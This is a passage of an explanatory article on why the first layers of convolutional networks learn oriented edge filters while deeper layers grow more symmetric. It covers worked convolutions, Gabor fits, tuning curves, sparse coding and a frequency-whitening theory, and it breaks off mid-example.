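# Oriented filters in the first layers of convolutional networks and symmetric filters in the deeper ones

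## Convolution, filters and the claim about depth

A convolutional neural network processes an image through a series of layers, each of which compares small patches of its input with small grids of numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and training gradually adjusts them until the network does its task well, such as naming the main object in a photograph. In the first layer of a trained network, many of the grids are easy to recognise as detectors for edges at a particular angle. The grids in deeper layers are harder to interpret, and some researchers have found that they become more symmetric with depth. It is less clear how general this trend is, and whether it reveals anything about how the network processes an image.

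### One convolution by hand

Take a greyscale patch six pixels wide and six high, dark on the left (brightness 0) and bright on the right (brightness 10), and a 3×3 grid of weights, a kernel:

```
  kernel             patch
-1   0   1      0  0  0  10 10 10
-1   0   1      0  0  0  10 10 10
-1   0   1      0  0  0  10 10 10
                0  0  0  10 10 10
                0  0  0  10 10 10
                0  0  0  10 10 10
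```

Convolution starts with the kernel over the top left corner of the patch, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the nine products. Every pixel there is 0, so the sum is 0. The kernel then moves one pixel to the right. Its right-hand column lies over three bright pixels and its left-hand column over three dark ones, which gives 3 × 10 − 3 × 0 = 30. The next step also gives 30, and the last gives 30 − 30 = 0, because both outer columns are over bright pixels. All the rows of the patch are alike, so the full result, called the activation map, is a 4×4 grid in which every row is 0, 30, 30, 0. Its values are large where brightness rises from left to right and zero where the patch is flat.

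When the edge runs horizontally, the kernel's left and right columns always cover the same values, so the map is zero everywhere. A diagonal edge gives at most 20. The kernel therefore responds strongly to edges at one angle and weakly, or not at all, to edges at others, which is what "orientation selectivity" means.

If the bright half is on the left instead, the map contains −30 where it used to contain 30. Most of the networks discussed below follow the convolution with rectification, or ReLU, which sets every negative value to zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). This keeps the response to the dark-to-bright edge and removes the response to the bright-to-dark edge. To detect both, a network needs a second kernel with the signs reversed. ReLU also keeps a deep network from being equivalent to a shallow one. Without it, one can combine a chain of kernels in advance and apply them in a single step,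 as Frija-Altarac (2025) points out in a master's thesis, *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification*.

The kernel above is the Prewitt operator from classical image processing. A single row, −1, 0, 1, would also detect a vertical edge, but it is much more sensitive to noise. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, scaled both kernels to respond equally to a perfect edge and ran them over noise on a flat background. The standard deviation of the output was 20.93 for the single row and 12.29 for the three-row kernel, because summing along the edge averages out some of the noise.

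Strictly, convolution gives the kernel a half turn before sliding it, and without the turn the operation is called correlation. Birchfield notes that most image-processing libraries skip the turn, and the usual deep-learning libraries do too. The turn would flip the sign of the result for the kernel above, but would change nothing for a kernel that looks the same upside down. It hardly matters in a trained network, since training would produce the turned kernel instead.

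### Kernels, filters and layers

A colour image has three channels, one each for red, green and blue, and a layer has to deal with all of them. It does so with a separate kernel for each. A *kernel* is one k×k grid of weights applied to one input channel; a *filter* is the whole stack of kernels, one per input channel, whose outputs the layer adds together to make one output channel. If X_c is input channel c and K_{n,c} is the kernel that filter n applies to it, output channel n is

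Y_n = ReLU(b_n + Σ_c K_{n,c} ∗ X_c),

where ∗ is the sliding operation above and b_n is a single learned number, the bias.

A 3×3 filter on a colour image therefore has 27 weights. Each layer's output channels are the next layer's input channels, so the number of kernels grows quickly. The first layer of VGG16, a network described below, has 64 filters of three kernels each. Each filter in its second layer has 64 kernels, and its deepest layers each have 512 filters of 512 kernels, or 262,144 kernels per layer.

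Papers on this subject often use "filter" for both a single kernel and the full set of kernels that make up a filter, which can mislead. A first-layer filter acts on pixels, so one can print its three kernels as a small colour picture and see at a glance what it detects. A filter in a deep layer has hundreds of kernels, each acting on the output of some earlier filter, so no single picture captures it. Descriptions of the first layer therefore tend to be about filters, while statistics on the deeper layers tend to be about kernels. A kernel can have a simple shape even when the filter it belongs to does something complicated.

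The 6×6 patch shrank to 4×4 because the kernel has to fit inside it. Zero padding prevents this by surrounding the input with zeros; a border one pixel wide gives a 6×6 map from a 6×6 patch. But the zeros act as black pixels, so if the patch is bright on the left, the example kernel gives 30 down most of the left-hand side, where the picture has no edge.

Stride is the number of pixels the kernel moves at each step. A stride of 2 skips every other position, which halves the width and height of the map. Training images for these networks are commonly 224 pixels wide. Because that width is even, a 3×3 kernel with a stride of 2 covers the padding on the left edge but never reaches the padding on the right, and the same happens from top to bottom. *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues, 2025) connects this uneven coverage to asymmetric kernels in some layers.

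Pooling is another way to shrink a map. Max pooling usually divides the map into 2×2 blocks and keeps the largest value in each. In the worked example it turns the 4×4 map into a 2×2 map of 30s, which still records the edge but not its exact position. Some networks end by pooling over the entire map, so that the output depends only on whether a pattern is present. Birchfield demonstrates the benefit on a small scale with two networks trained to tell plus signs from circles near the centre of the image and tested on shapes near the corners. The network with separate weights for every pixel got 73.3% right, where guessing would give about 50%. The convolutional network, which pooled over the whole map, got 100%.

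The receptive field of a unit (one position in one activation map) is the region of the input image that can affect it. For a 3×3 kernel in the first layer, that region is 3×3 pixels. A second 3×3 layer extends it to 5×5 pixels, and strides and pooling widen it faster. Its size depends on how the layers are stacked, not on the values of the weights. This matters when people connect the pattern of weights in a kernel with how much of the image a network takes in.

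### Four networks

Much of the evidence comes from a few networks built to classify photographs from ImageNet, a hand-labelled collection whose competition version has about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories.

AlexNet won that competition in 2012 and set off the deep-learning boom in computer vision. It has five convolutional layers, and its first-layer filters are unusually easy to look at because they are large, at 11×11 pixels.

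VGG16, from 2014, replaced large kernels with a plain stack of 3×3 ones. It has 13 convolutional layers, with max pooling in between to shrink the feature maps.

ResNet50, from 2015, is much deeper. It adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, a shortcut that makes very deep networks trainable. Its first layer uses 7×7 kernels, and only 16 of its later layers use 3×3 kernels. Almost all the others use 1×1 kernels, each a single number with no spatial shape, so studying kernel shape reveals little about them.

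ConvNeXt, from 2022, is the most recent of the four and uses depthwise convolution, which applies one kernel to each channel and mixes the channels in a separate step. In *DOGNEXT*, Gardenal says that modern convolutional networks are generally moving toward this separation, and that it gives a better picture of what the kernels do. That seems right, since a depthwise filter has only one kernel, so "filter" and "kernel" refer to the same thing.

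AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50 are old by the standards of the field, and researchers still study them mainly because they are simple and familiar. In *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification*, a paper that shares its title with the thesis, Frija-Altarac and Toews (2025) say that VGG16 and ResNet50 are no longer state of the art and that they chose them for their well-known basic structure. The choice is sensible for a first study, but a regularity found in two networks of one era might be specific to those designs, and researchers need to check it in other networks before attributing it to convolutional networks in general.

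### The precedent in visual cortex

Biologists knew about cells that detect edges at particular angles long before anyone trained a network on photographs. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single neurons in a cat's visual cortex while showing it slides from a projector. One neuron fired when they changed the slide, in response to the faint line of shadow that the moving slide cast across the projection. They then tested lines at different angles and found that such a cell fires vigorously for a line at one particular angle and much less, if at all, for others. The simplest of these cells, which they named simple cells, have neighbouring zones where light excites or inhibits the cell, much like the positive and negative columns of the kernel above. Hubel and Wiesel shared in the 1981 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for their work on the visual system.

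Convolutional networks owe part of their layout to this research. Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, trace it to Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron, which alternated two kinds of layer modelled loosely on cells in the cortex. One performed something like a local convolution followed by ReLU, and the other something like average pooling. Modern networks inherited this arrangement of layers, but their weights come from training, so the oriented filters in AlexNet's first layer are a finding that needs explaining.

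### The claim and its three parts

Frija-Altarac puts the claim about depth into a single sentence of the thesis. It contains three separate statements:

1. The filters of the first layers are mostly oriented, each tuned to edges at some angle.
2. The kernels of deeper layers are increasingly symmetric.
3. The change from one to the other marks a move from local to global processing.

The wording of the last part is careful. The trend is described as "suggesting a transition from local feature extraction to global integration".

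The orientation of first-layer filters is largely visible in pictures of them. *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024), one of many works that reproduce the 96 first-layer filters of AlexNet, describes them as responding to edges of different orientations and degrees of fineness, and to contrasts between opposing colours. It likens them to neurons in the early visual cortex of higher mammals. Many of the oriented filters resemble Gabor functions, which are sine waves that fade out away from the centre. Some filters are coloured blobs with no preferred angle, so the layer can only be called mostly oriented.

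The deeper layers contain too many kernels to inspect by eye, often hundreds of thousands, so their symmetry has to be measured statistically. Studies differ in what they count as symmetric, which kernels they include and how they combine them. Frija-Altarac scored individual kernels in VGG16 and ResNet50, keeping only the strongest tenth of the filters in each layer and the strongest tenth of the channels within those filters. The kernels were mainly asymmetric in the early layers and mainly symmetric in the deeper ones. Alsallakh and colleagues instead averaged all the kernels in each layer and scored the mean kernel. They too found the lowest symmetry in the first layer of VGG16 and of Inception-V3, another ImageNet classifier. Symmetry tended to rise in later layers, though in ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, it dropped sharply at certain layers.

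These results point the same way, but they are not fully interchangeable, because a mean kernel can be symmetric when the individual kernels are not. Averaging the kernel from the worked example with its mirror image cancels every weight to zero. If the same small positive constant is added to every weight in both kernels, their average is perfectly symmetric even though each kernel is still lopsided.

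A kernel can be symmetric and still be oriented. One with the columns −1, 2, −1 detects a thin vertical line and is as oriented as the edge detector, yet it stays the same when flipped left to right or top to bottom. A quarter turn changes it, so it fails a strict definition of symmetry, which requires a kernel to stay the same under every rotation and reflection of a square, though it passes a looser one. The strict definition links the first two parts of the claim. *Use of symmetric kernels for convolutional neural networks* (2018) observes that units with highly symmetric kernels respond in the same way to edges of different orientations, and so cannot pick out edges at one particular angle.

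The claim that this trend reflects a shift from local to global processing is an interpretation, and measurements of kernel shape alone cannot establish it. Some of its appeal comes from an already popular picture in which a network starts with edges, assembles them into parts and ends with whole objects. Hadji and Wildes report this as a view that people advocate, and connect it with the growth of the receptive field. But the receptive field grows with depth in any such stack of layers, including one with random weights or one built entirely from edge detectors. Supporting the interpretation would require showing that symmetric kernels contribute something to global processing beyond what depth already provides.

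## What first-layer filters look like

Many first-layer filters plainly look like stripes or edges in pictures, so checking whether most of them are oriented is easier than checking the rest of the claim. To measure orientation instead of judging it by eye, researchers either fit a standard formula to a filter's weights or apply the filter to striped patterns at many angles and record the responses.

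### The Gabor function

The usual formula is the Gabor function, a wave that fades out under a bell-shaped (Gaussian) envelope:

g(x, y) = A · exp(−x′²/2σ_x² − y′²/2σ_y²) · cos(2πf x′ + φ)

Here x′ and y′ are a pixel's coordinates after one moves the origin to the filter's centre (x₀, y₀) and rotates the axes by an angle θ:

x′ = (x − x₀) cos θ + (y − y₀) sin θ
y′ = −(x − x₀) sin θ + (y − y₀) cos θ

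That makes eight adjustable numbers:

- A, the amplitude, sets how large the weights are.
- x₀ and y₀ place the pattern within the filter.
- θ is the direction in which the wave runs. At θ = 0 it runs from left to right, so the stripes are vertical and the filter responds best to vertical edges or lines.
- f, the frequency, is the number of cycles per pixel. A high f means thin stripes and sensitivity to fine detail.
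- σ_x and σ_y are the widths of the envelope across and along the stripes. A larger σ_x leaves room for more stripes and a larger σ_y makes them longer.
- φ, the phase, shifts the wave sideways under the envelope.

The phase φ determines whether the filter detects edges or bars. At φ = −90° the cosine becomes a sine, which is negative on one side of the centre and positive on the other, so the filter detects edges. Rotating the filter by a half turn reverses every sign, which makes it odd. At φ = 0 the wave has a peak in the middle and a trough on either side, so the filter detects bars. A half turn leaves this filter unchanged, which makes it even.

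Small examples are easy to build. Let the envelope fall to half its height one pixel from the centre (σ_x = σ_y ≈ 0.85), and read off the function at nine points. With A = 4, an odd Gabor of frequency 1/4 and an even one of frequency 1/2 give these kernels:

```
 odd (edge)       even (bar)
-1   0   1       -1   2  -1
-2   0   2       -2   4  -2
-1   0   1       -1   2  -1
```

The odd kernel is the Sobel operator, a close relative of the Prewitt operator in the earlier worked example. Now apply both to an edge, with every row of the image reading 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10, and to a thin bright line, with every row reading 0, 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0. Each row of the output is then:

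| | Edge | Thin line |
|---|---|---|
| Odd kernel | 0, 40, 40, 0 | 0, 40, 0, −40, 0 |
| Even kernel | 0, −40, 40, 0 | 0, −40, 80, −40, 0 |

The odd kernel gives a clear positive response along the edge and exactly zero at the middle of the line. The even kernel gives its largest response, 80, at the middle of the line. It also responds to edges, giving 40 after ReLU on the bright side, so "bar detector" describes the pattern it responds to most strongly, but not the only one.

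### Tuning curves

A formula fitted to the weights describes a filter's shape, while a tuning curve shows how strongly the filter responds to stripes at different angles. The method comes from the study of visual cortex. The experimenter uses a grating, a set of parallel stripes whose brightness varies as a sine wave. Keeping the contrast and stripe width fixed, the experimenter slides the grating through one full cycle and records the largest response, then does the same every few degrees until the angles cover 180°, after which the patterns repeat. The tuning curve plots the largest response against angle. Its peak gives the preferred orientation, and its width shows how selective the filter is. Experimenters usually try several stripe widths, since a filter may respond weakly to stripes of the wrong width.

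For a first-layer filter one can calculate the curve directly from the weights. These are the values for the two kernels above, with stripes that repeat every eight pixels, as a fraction of each kernel's best response:

| Tilt of the stripes from vertical | 0° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd kernel | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Even kernel | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0 |

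Both kernels are oriented, but the odd one is broadly tuned. Stripes tilted by 60° still produce almost half its maximum response. A 3×3 grid has little room for sharper tuning. AlexNet's 11×11 filters can hold several long stripes, so their tuning can be much narrower.

Neuroscientists often reduce the curve to a single index, the response at the best angle minus the response at right angles to it, divided by the sum of the two. A filter with no preferred angle scores 0. Both kernels here score the maximum of 1 because neither responds to horizontal stripes. The index doesn't capture the difference in width between their curves, so the whole curve is worth looking at where one is available.

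Beyond the first layer, a unit's response depends on everything before it, so researchers have to run test images through the network to study it. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used tuning curves and synthetic images to study units that respond to curved lines. They concede that such tests cannot fully rule out that some rare, quite different pattern also activates the unit. Tests with gratings are limited too, since a black-and-white grating cannot test a filter's response to colour, which matters a good deal in the first layer.

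### Counting the filters

AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters are the best-known set. Its designers trained it on two graphics processors, with 48 of the filters on each. One set of 48 came out largely grey and contains most of the crisp, striped filters, while the other came out largely coloured and has many soft blobs. This split roughly separates the filters that detect edges from those that detect colour, but *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* does not count how many there are of each kind.

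Matching filters to named concepts does not work well in the first layer. Network Dissection compares the regions where a unit is most active, across a large set of images, with regions that people have labelled. The score is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. In MIT CSAIL's published results for the 96 first-layer units of an AlexNet-type network, only 13 reached a score of 0.04, a very low bar. Most of their labels were colours, such as red and yellow, or textures, especially "veined". I would not read this as evidence against oriented filters, because the labels cover colours, textures and objects but not angles.

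In InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier from Google, 85% of the first-layer filters detect either lines or contrasts between colours, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, which summarised a study of the network by Chris Olah and collaborators at OpenAI. Because this figure combines both groups, the share of oriented filters could be well below 85%. The share also depends on whether colour-contrast filters with a preferred angle count as oriented, such as one that is red on the left and green on the right.

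The line detectors in InceptionV1 nearly always come in pairs, each the negative of the other, as one would expect in a network with ReLU. Many of the filters are rather messy and match the ideal Gabor shape less well than those of later networks.

A recent sorting comes from research on a different question. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, wanted to know what a network learns from event cameras, which record only changes in brightness. They took a ResNet-34, another smaller relative of ResNet50, and trained it on ordinary photographs to imitate the outputs of a second network that had learned from event recordings. They sorted its 64 first-layer filters into three types:

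- smooth gradients of a single colour that span the whole filter
- filters split between two nearly complementary colours
- Gabor-like edge detectors

These are much the same types as in the older networks, though Kihara and colleagues do not say how many filters belong to each. The types were clearest when the network learned purely by imitation. A ResNet-34 trained in the usual way had noisier filters with more fine-grained patterns, so not all standard networks have a first layer full of clean Gabor functions.

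### Grey edges and coloured blobs

The relationship between a first-layer filter's three kernels determines whether it responds to brightness or to colour. Suppose all three are the Prewitt operator, which gave 30 at an edge where the values rose from 0 to 10. At a grey edge, red, green and blue rise together, and the filter gives 30 + 30 + 30 = 90. Reversing the signs of the blue kernel and setting the green one to zero changes the response at the same edge to 30 − 30 = 0. An edge from pure blue to pure red now gives 60, because red rises while blue falls. The second filter is just as oriented as the first but does not respond to brightness.

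Frija-Altarac and Toews found two kinds of oriented filter in the first layers of VGG16 and ResNet50. They plotted each kernel's horizontal and vertical gradient components as a point on a plane, so that the point's direction from the centre shows which way the kernel's weights increase. The points had no pattern before training. After training, the three kernels of a strongly oriented filter usually pointed the same way, and the filter looked grey. In some filters the kernels pointed in opposite directions, and these filters showed colour gradients, such as yellow to blue.

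The symmetric filters in the same layers tended to be coloured and sparse, with few strong weights. In the first layer, symmetric filters each cover a few pixels and seem to pick up local colour, so symmetry alone does not make a filter global, whatever symmetric filters do deeper in the network.

A centred bar detector has two identical sides, so it has no ramp in either direction and lands at the centre of the plane, as do kernels with no orientation. The plots therefore show how edge detectors line up across the colour channels but give little information about bars.

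Kihara and colleagues measured the average correlation between a filter's colour channels across the whole layer. Identical channels would score 1. The ordinary ResNet-34 scored 0.549, about what one would expect from a mixture of grey and coloured filters. The network trained purely by imitation scored 0.747. Its filters were greyer, which makes sense because event recordings contain no colour, but its ImageNet accuracy was only 53.5%, against 73.9% for the ordinary network. When imitation was only a small part of the training objective, the correlation stayed at 0.544. The training signal can evidently change the balance between grey and coloured filters, though here that took a drastic change in the objective.

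### When the symmetric filter comes first

In some networks, the order in the claim is reversed, with symmetric filters first and oriented ones after them. *Emergence of Lie Symmetries in Functional Architectures Learned by CNNs* (Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues, 2021) describes a network modelled on the early visual system. Signals travel from the eye to the visual cortex through a relay, the lateral geniculate nucleus, whose cells respond to small spots of light or dark and have no preferred angle. To imitate this relay, the researchers put a layer with a single 11×11 filter in front of an otherwise fairly conventional network. That filter's output was the only input to the next layer, which had 64 filters of 7×7. They trained the network on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories.

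Nothing in the design required the single filter to be symmetric, but training made it nearly so. It came to resemble a standard model of the relay cells, the Laplacian of Gaussian:

L(x, y) = −(1/πσ⁴) · [1 − (x² + y²)/2σ²] · exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ²)

The coordinates enter only as x² + y², the squared distance from the centre, so the function is the same in every direction and its tuning curve is flat. It has a negative centre inside a positive ring. The correlation between the trained filter and the best-fitting function of this kind was 93.67%, so the formula accounts for about 88% of the variation in the weights (the square of the correlation).

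Oriented filters appeared in the next layer. Bertoni and colleagues fitted a Gabor function to each of its 64 filters and found an average correlation of 89.14%, which means the fits explain roughly 79% of the variation. That is a good fit, since the function has only eight adjustable numbers and each filter has 49 weights. They classed a filter as odd if its phase was within 45° of a pure sine wave and as even otherwise. Both groups covered the range of angles fairly uniformly, and most filters had high frequencies, which suit thin boundaries.

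When Bertoni and colleagues trained the same network without the extra layer, its first layer contained both oriented filters and round, blob-like ones. With the extra layer in place, the blobs disappeared from the layer behind it, apparently because the extra layer's single filter had taken over their function. They say that the layer behind it contained only sharply oriented filters, which is slightly too strong, since they also point out a few with complicated shapes that are neither oriented nor blob-like. Because the images were grey, the blobs cannot have been colour detectors like the ones in VGG16 and ResNet50.

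A single filter is an extreme restriction, which leaves open how narrow a layer has to be before symmetry comes first. *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex* (Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues, 2019) varied the width of the second layer in a two-layer convolutional model of the retina. The first layer had 32 channels, and the second had 32, 4, 2 or 1. A further network, representing the visual cortex, used 32 channels again and classified the image. This study also used greyscale CIFAR-10, with 9×9 kernels throughout, and trained ten copies of each design from different random starting weights.

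They measured which pattern of pixels excites each channel, rather than looking at kernels, by calculating how the channel's activation changes when each pixel of a blank image is altered slightly. This makes layers at different depths comparable, but captures only the roughly linear part of the response. With 32 channels at the end of the simulated retina, most of the patterns were oriented. With 4, 2 or 1, they were centre-surround, meaning a spot inside a ring of opposite sign, and oriented patterns appeared one layer later, where the network widened again. Adding a second narrow layer, to represent the relay between eye and cortex, produced centre-surround patterns in both narrow layers and delayed the oriented ones by another layer.

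Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether centre-surround patterns emerged because there were few different filters or because few units carried the signal. The two go together in a convolutional layer, because every position uses the same filters. So they trained a version in which each position in the retina had its own weights, which allowed many different filters but kept the number of units low. Centre-surround patterns still emerged, so the limit on how much information gets through seems to matter more than the limit on filter variety.

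In the cortex part of the model, an oriented unit typically took input from symmetric centre-surround units lying along the edge it detected, much as Hubel and Wiesel had proposed for the brain. Later layers had complex patterns that were neither clearly oriented nor round.

Both experiments suggest that orientation comes first in AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50 partly because their first layers are wide, with 64 or 96 filters. A layer that wide can have separate filters for many angles. If a layer has only one filter, making it oriented would weaken or remove edges at other angles before any later layer could use them. Convolution therefore does not by itself produce the sequence from oriented to symmetric filters. In Lindsey and colleagues' results, however, the first layer of the retina had no well-defined structure, even in the wide version, and the oriented patterns appeared in the second.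 This shows that a trained first layer need not consist of recognisable edge detectors, but their networks were small and their images tiny, so it does not overturn what people see in ImageNet classifiers.

First-layer filters may also depend on how many layers follow. *Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity* (Slapik, 2025) trained small networks with two to five layers on colour CIFAR-10, each with six 5×5 filters in the first layer. The first-layer filters in the two-layer networks were more selective, meaning that they responded strongly to a few images and weakly to the rest. One selective filter, a red square on a blue background, responded more to aeroplanes than to birds. A less selective one, a green line above a pink line, responded about equally to both, so later layers had to distinguish them. On a second measure, preference for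 one category of object, the two-layer networks scored clearly higher than those with four or five layers, but their lead over three-layer networks was not statistically significant. Slapik did not measure selectivity for angle, so it remains unclear whether shallow networks have fewer oriented first-layer filters.

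## Why training produces oriented first-layer filters

AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50 learn oriented first-layer filters even though their training objectives don't explicitly reward edge detection. One explanation is that photographs are full of edges, so many methods of learning from photographs will find edge detectors, whether or not there are objects to recognise. This has better support than the explanation that networks learn edge detectors because they help with recognising objects, but research on image statistics does not yet fully explain what happens in a trained classifier.

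### Oriented filters without labels

The classic evidence comes from a model that had no labels and no task beyond describing its input. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), described each small patch of a photograph, I, as a weighted sum of patterns φ_i:

I(x, y) = Σ_i a_i φ_i(x, y)

The patterns are the same for every patch, while the coefficients a_i change from one patch to the next. Training looks for patterns and coefficients that make this quantity small:

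E = Σ_{x,y} [I(x, y) − Σ_i a_i φ_i(x, y)]² + μ Σ_i S(a_i/σ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes use of the patterns, with weight μ and scaling constant σ. One choice for S is log(1 + x²). With σ = 1, S sums to 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39 for two coefficients of 1, but is log 3 ≈ 1.10 for a single coefficient of √2, which has the same total squared size. The penalty is lower when the activity is concentrated in one pattern, so the model learns patterns that let it describe each patch with only a few of them, which is called sparse coding.

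Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16×16 patches from ten photographs of natural scenery. After about 400,000 patches, the vast majority of the patterns were oriented, confined to part of the patch and sensitive to a limited range of stripe widths, much like simple cells in the visual cortex. The patterns were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for the cells' receptive fields.

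Olshausen and Field used artificial images to test whether the method produces oriented patterns from any input. The model learned single pixels from images built of scattered single pixels, and gratings from images built of a few overlapping gratings. The short, localised edges therefore came from the photographs.

The exact form of the sparsity penalty matters little. Olshausen and Field got similar results from three versions of it, and *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (2023) reports localised, oriented filters from every stricter penalty tested. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* compared three kinds of network trained on a million patches. All three learned Gabor-like filters, though sparse coding gave the sharpest tuning.

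The reverse order, with symmetric filters first, does not require labels either. *Efficient Visual Coding* (2013) applied sparse principal component analysis, another unsupervised method, before sparse coding. The first stage learned centre-surround filters and the second learned oriented edge detectors, the same order that Lindsey and colleagues found in classifiers with a narrow layer.

### Why pairs of pixels are not enough

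A simpler method, principal component analysis (PCA), does not give this result. PCA finds the pattern along which patches vary most, then the pattern that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so the first components are coarse, such as overall brightness and gradual ramps, and the later ones are finer. Most components extend over the whole patch and look nothing like the receptive fields of simple cells.

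A few of the early components do look oriented, but Olshausen and Field showed that edges don't cause this. They got identical-looking components from images that matched natural photographs in strength at every spatial frequency but had random phases. Randomising the phases shifts the waves that make up an image relative to one another, which destroys its edges.

PCA cannot distinguish the two sorts of image because it uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels. Two bright pixels might belong to a line or might be unrelated, and telling which requires at least a third pixel. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, demonstrated this with a picture of squiggly lines. They generated one picture that matched the statistics of all pairs of pixels up to eight apart, but the lines were lost. A second picture matched the joint statistics of 3×3 blocks,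 and the lines survived, even though each block covers a much smaller area.

These results concern filters that act on pixels, although Hadji and Wildes argue that every layer should learn oriented filters. A theory of the first layer that uses only pairwise correlations cannot explain a preference for edges over phase-scrambled noise.

### Measuring the first layer by frequency

The most detailed account of the first layer in actual classifiers is a theory of this pairwise kind. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, began by measuring how strongly a whole layer responds to coarse and fine patterns. They cut the training images into patches the size of a filter and found the principal components of the patches, u_1, u_2 and so on. A 3×3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, so there are 27 components. For each one they calculated

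e_i² = (1/K) Σ_k (w_k · u_i)²

where K is the number of filters and w_k is filter k written out as a list of weights. The product w_k · u_i is large if the filter contains a lot of pattern i. The list of values e_1, e_2, … is the layer's energy profile. The correlation between two profiles shows how similar two layers are in this respect, even if their filters come in a different order or differ in overall scale.

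They applied this to VGG11, a shallower relative of VGG16, and to ResNet18. The datasets were CIFAR-10, its 100-category version CIFAR-100, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces.

| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 from different random starts | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| VGG11 with different first-layer widths | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
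| VGG11 with true and with random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| VGG11 after and before training | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

Before training, the first layer's response is roughly flat across spatial frequencies. After training, it peaks at intermediate frequencies and is weak for very coarse or very fine patterns. This trained profile is almost the same regardless of the network's initial weights.

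The comparison with random labels is the most informative. Chowers and Weiss assigned the training images to categories at random, so a network could only memorise them. There is no reason for intermediate frequencies to be especially good for recognising arbitrary categories, yet the profile was nearly the same as with true labels. Usefulness for object recognition therefore cannot be the main reason for the profile.

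### A formula for the profile

To find out what the reason is, Chowers and Weiss analysed a network simple enough to solve on paper. It applies K filters to the image without ReLU, averages each filter's output over all positions and adds up the averages to make a prediction. Gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that reduces the error, trains it to minimise the squared error. After t steps, the profile is

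e_i = c · |1 − (1 − ηλ_i²)^t| / λ_i + ξ_i

This is their formula with the fixed factors gathered into the constant c. The other symbols are:

- λ_i, the strength of component i in the training patches. Its definition is the same as that of e_i, with patches in place of filters. It is large for coarse patterns and small for fine ones.
- η, the learning rate, which sets the size of each step.
- ξ_i, whatever remains of the starting weights. It shrinks towards zero if those weights are small.

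Because the network is linear, its prediction depends only on the average patch and the average filter, and training changes the average filter along each principal component separately. Along component i, each step moves the filter a fraction ηλ_i² of the remaining distance to its final value, so after t steps it has covered 1 − (1 − ηλ_i²)^t of the total distance. Coarse components have a large λ_i, so the filter reaches its final value along them much sooner than along fine ones.

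The final value for a component is its correlation with the labels (strictly, their average product) divided by λ_i². The theorem assumes that the true correlation is zero, but any finite training set has small accidental correlations whose typical size is proportional to λ_i. Dividing λ_i by λ_i² gives 1/λ_i, the other part of the formula. Random labels produce accidental correlations just as true labels do, so the profile should be the same for both.

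Some invented numbers show where the peak comes from. Take three components with strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1, and let η = 0.005, c = 1 and ξ_i = 0:

| Training steps | Coarse (λ = 10) | Medium (λ = 1) | Fine (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| No limit | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

At first the filters respond mainly to the coarse pattern. By 100 steps they respond most to the medium one, and with unlimited training they would respond most to the fine one. The peak at intermediate frequencies appears when training stops partway.

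In the limit, e_i is proportional to 1/λ_i, so the stronger a component is in the images, the more weakly the filters respond to it. Every component therefore ends up equally strong in the layer's output, which is called whitening. Whitening also removes the correlation between outputs at different positions. If training stops after a finite number of steps, the network has whitened only the stronger components.

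### How well the theory fits

The formula was not guaranteed to apply to real classifiers, which have many layers and use ReLU. Chowers and Weiss fixed the learning rate and searched for the number of steps that gave the best match. The correlation between the formula and the measured profile was 0.94 for CIFAR-10, 0.96 for CelebA and 0.90 on average for five ImageNet models, compared with about 0.1 for random starting weights. Adjusting the number of steps gives the formula only a little freedom to fit a curve with 27 or more points.

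They also tested the theory by changing the data. First, they relabelled CIFAR-10 according to how much of a chosen component each image contained, which broke the assumption that labels and components are unrelated. The profiles for true and random labels should then differ, and for the 15th component their correlation fell to around 0. In a second experiment, they strengthened one component in every patch, and the measured profile changed as the formula predicted. These tests are more convincing than the fits alone because the predictions could easily have been wrong.

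Whitening in real networks is only partial. The original colour values at positions ten pixels apart had a correlation above 0.5, and random filters barely changed it. Trained filters reduced it to around 0.2, while perfect whitening would have reduced it to zero.

That measurement also fits poorly with the theorem's assumption that different patches of an image are uncorrelated. The model is also an odd classifier, because under its assumptions a linear network can learn only chance patterns in the training set. The model's success with real networks is therefore partly an empirical finding, which the proof alone would not have justified expecting.

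### What whitening leaves open

An energy profile records how much a layer responds to each frequency, added up over all its filters. It does not record how the layer divides that response among them. Here are two detectors for thin lines, followed by their sum and their difference:

```
vertical     horizontal      sum          difference
-1  2 -1     -1 -1 -1     -2  1 -2        0  3  0
-1  2 -1      2  2  2      1  4  1       -3  0 -3
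-1  2 -1     -1 -1 -1     -2  1 -2        0  3  0
```

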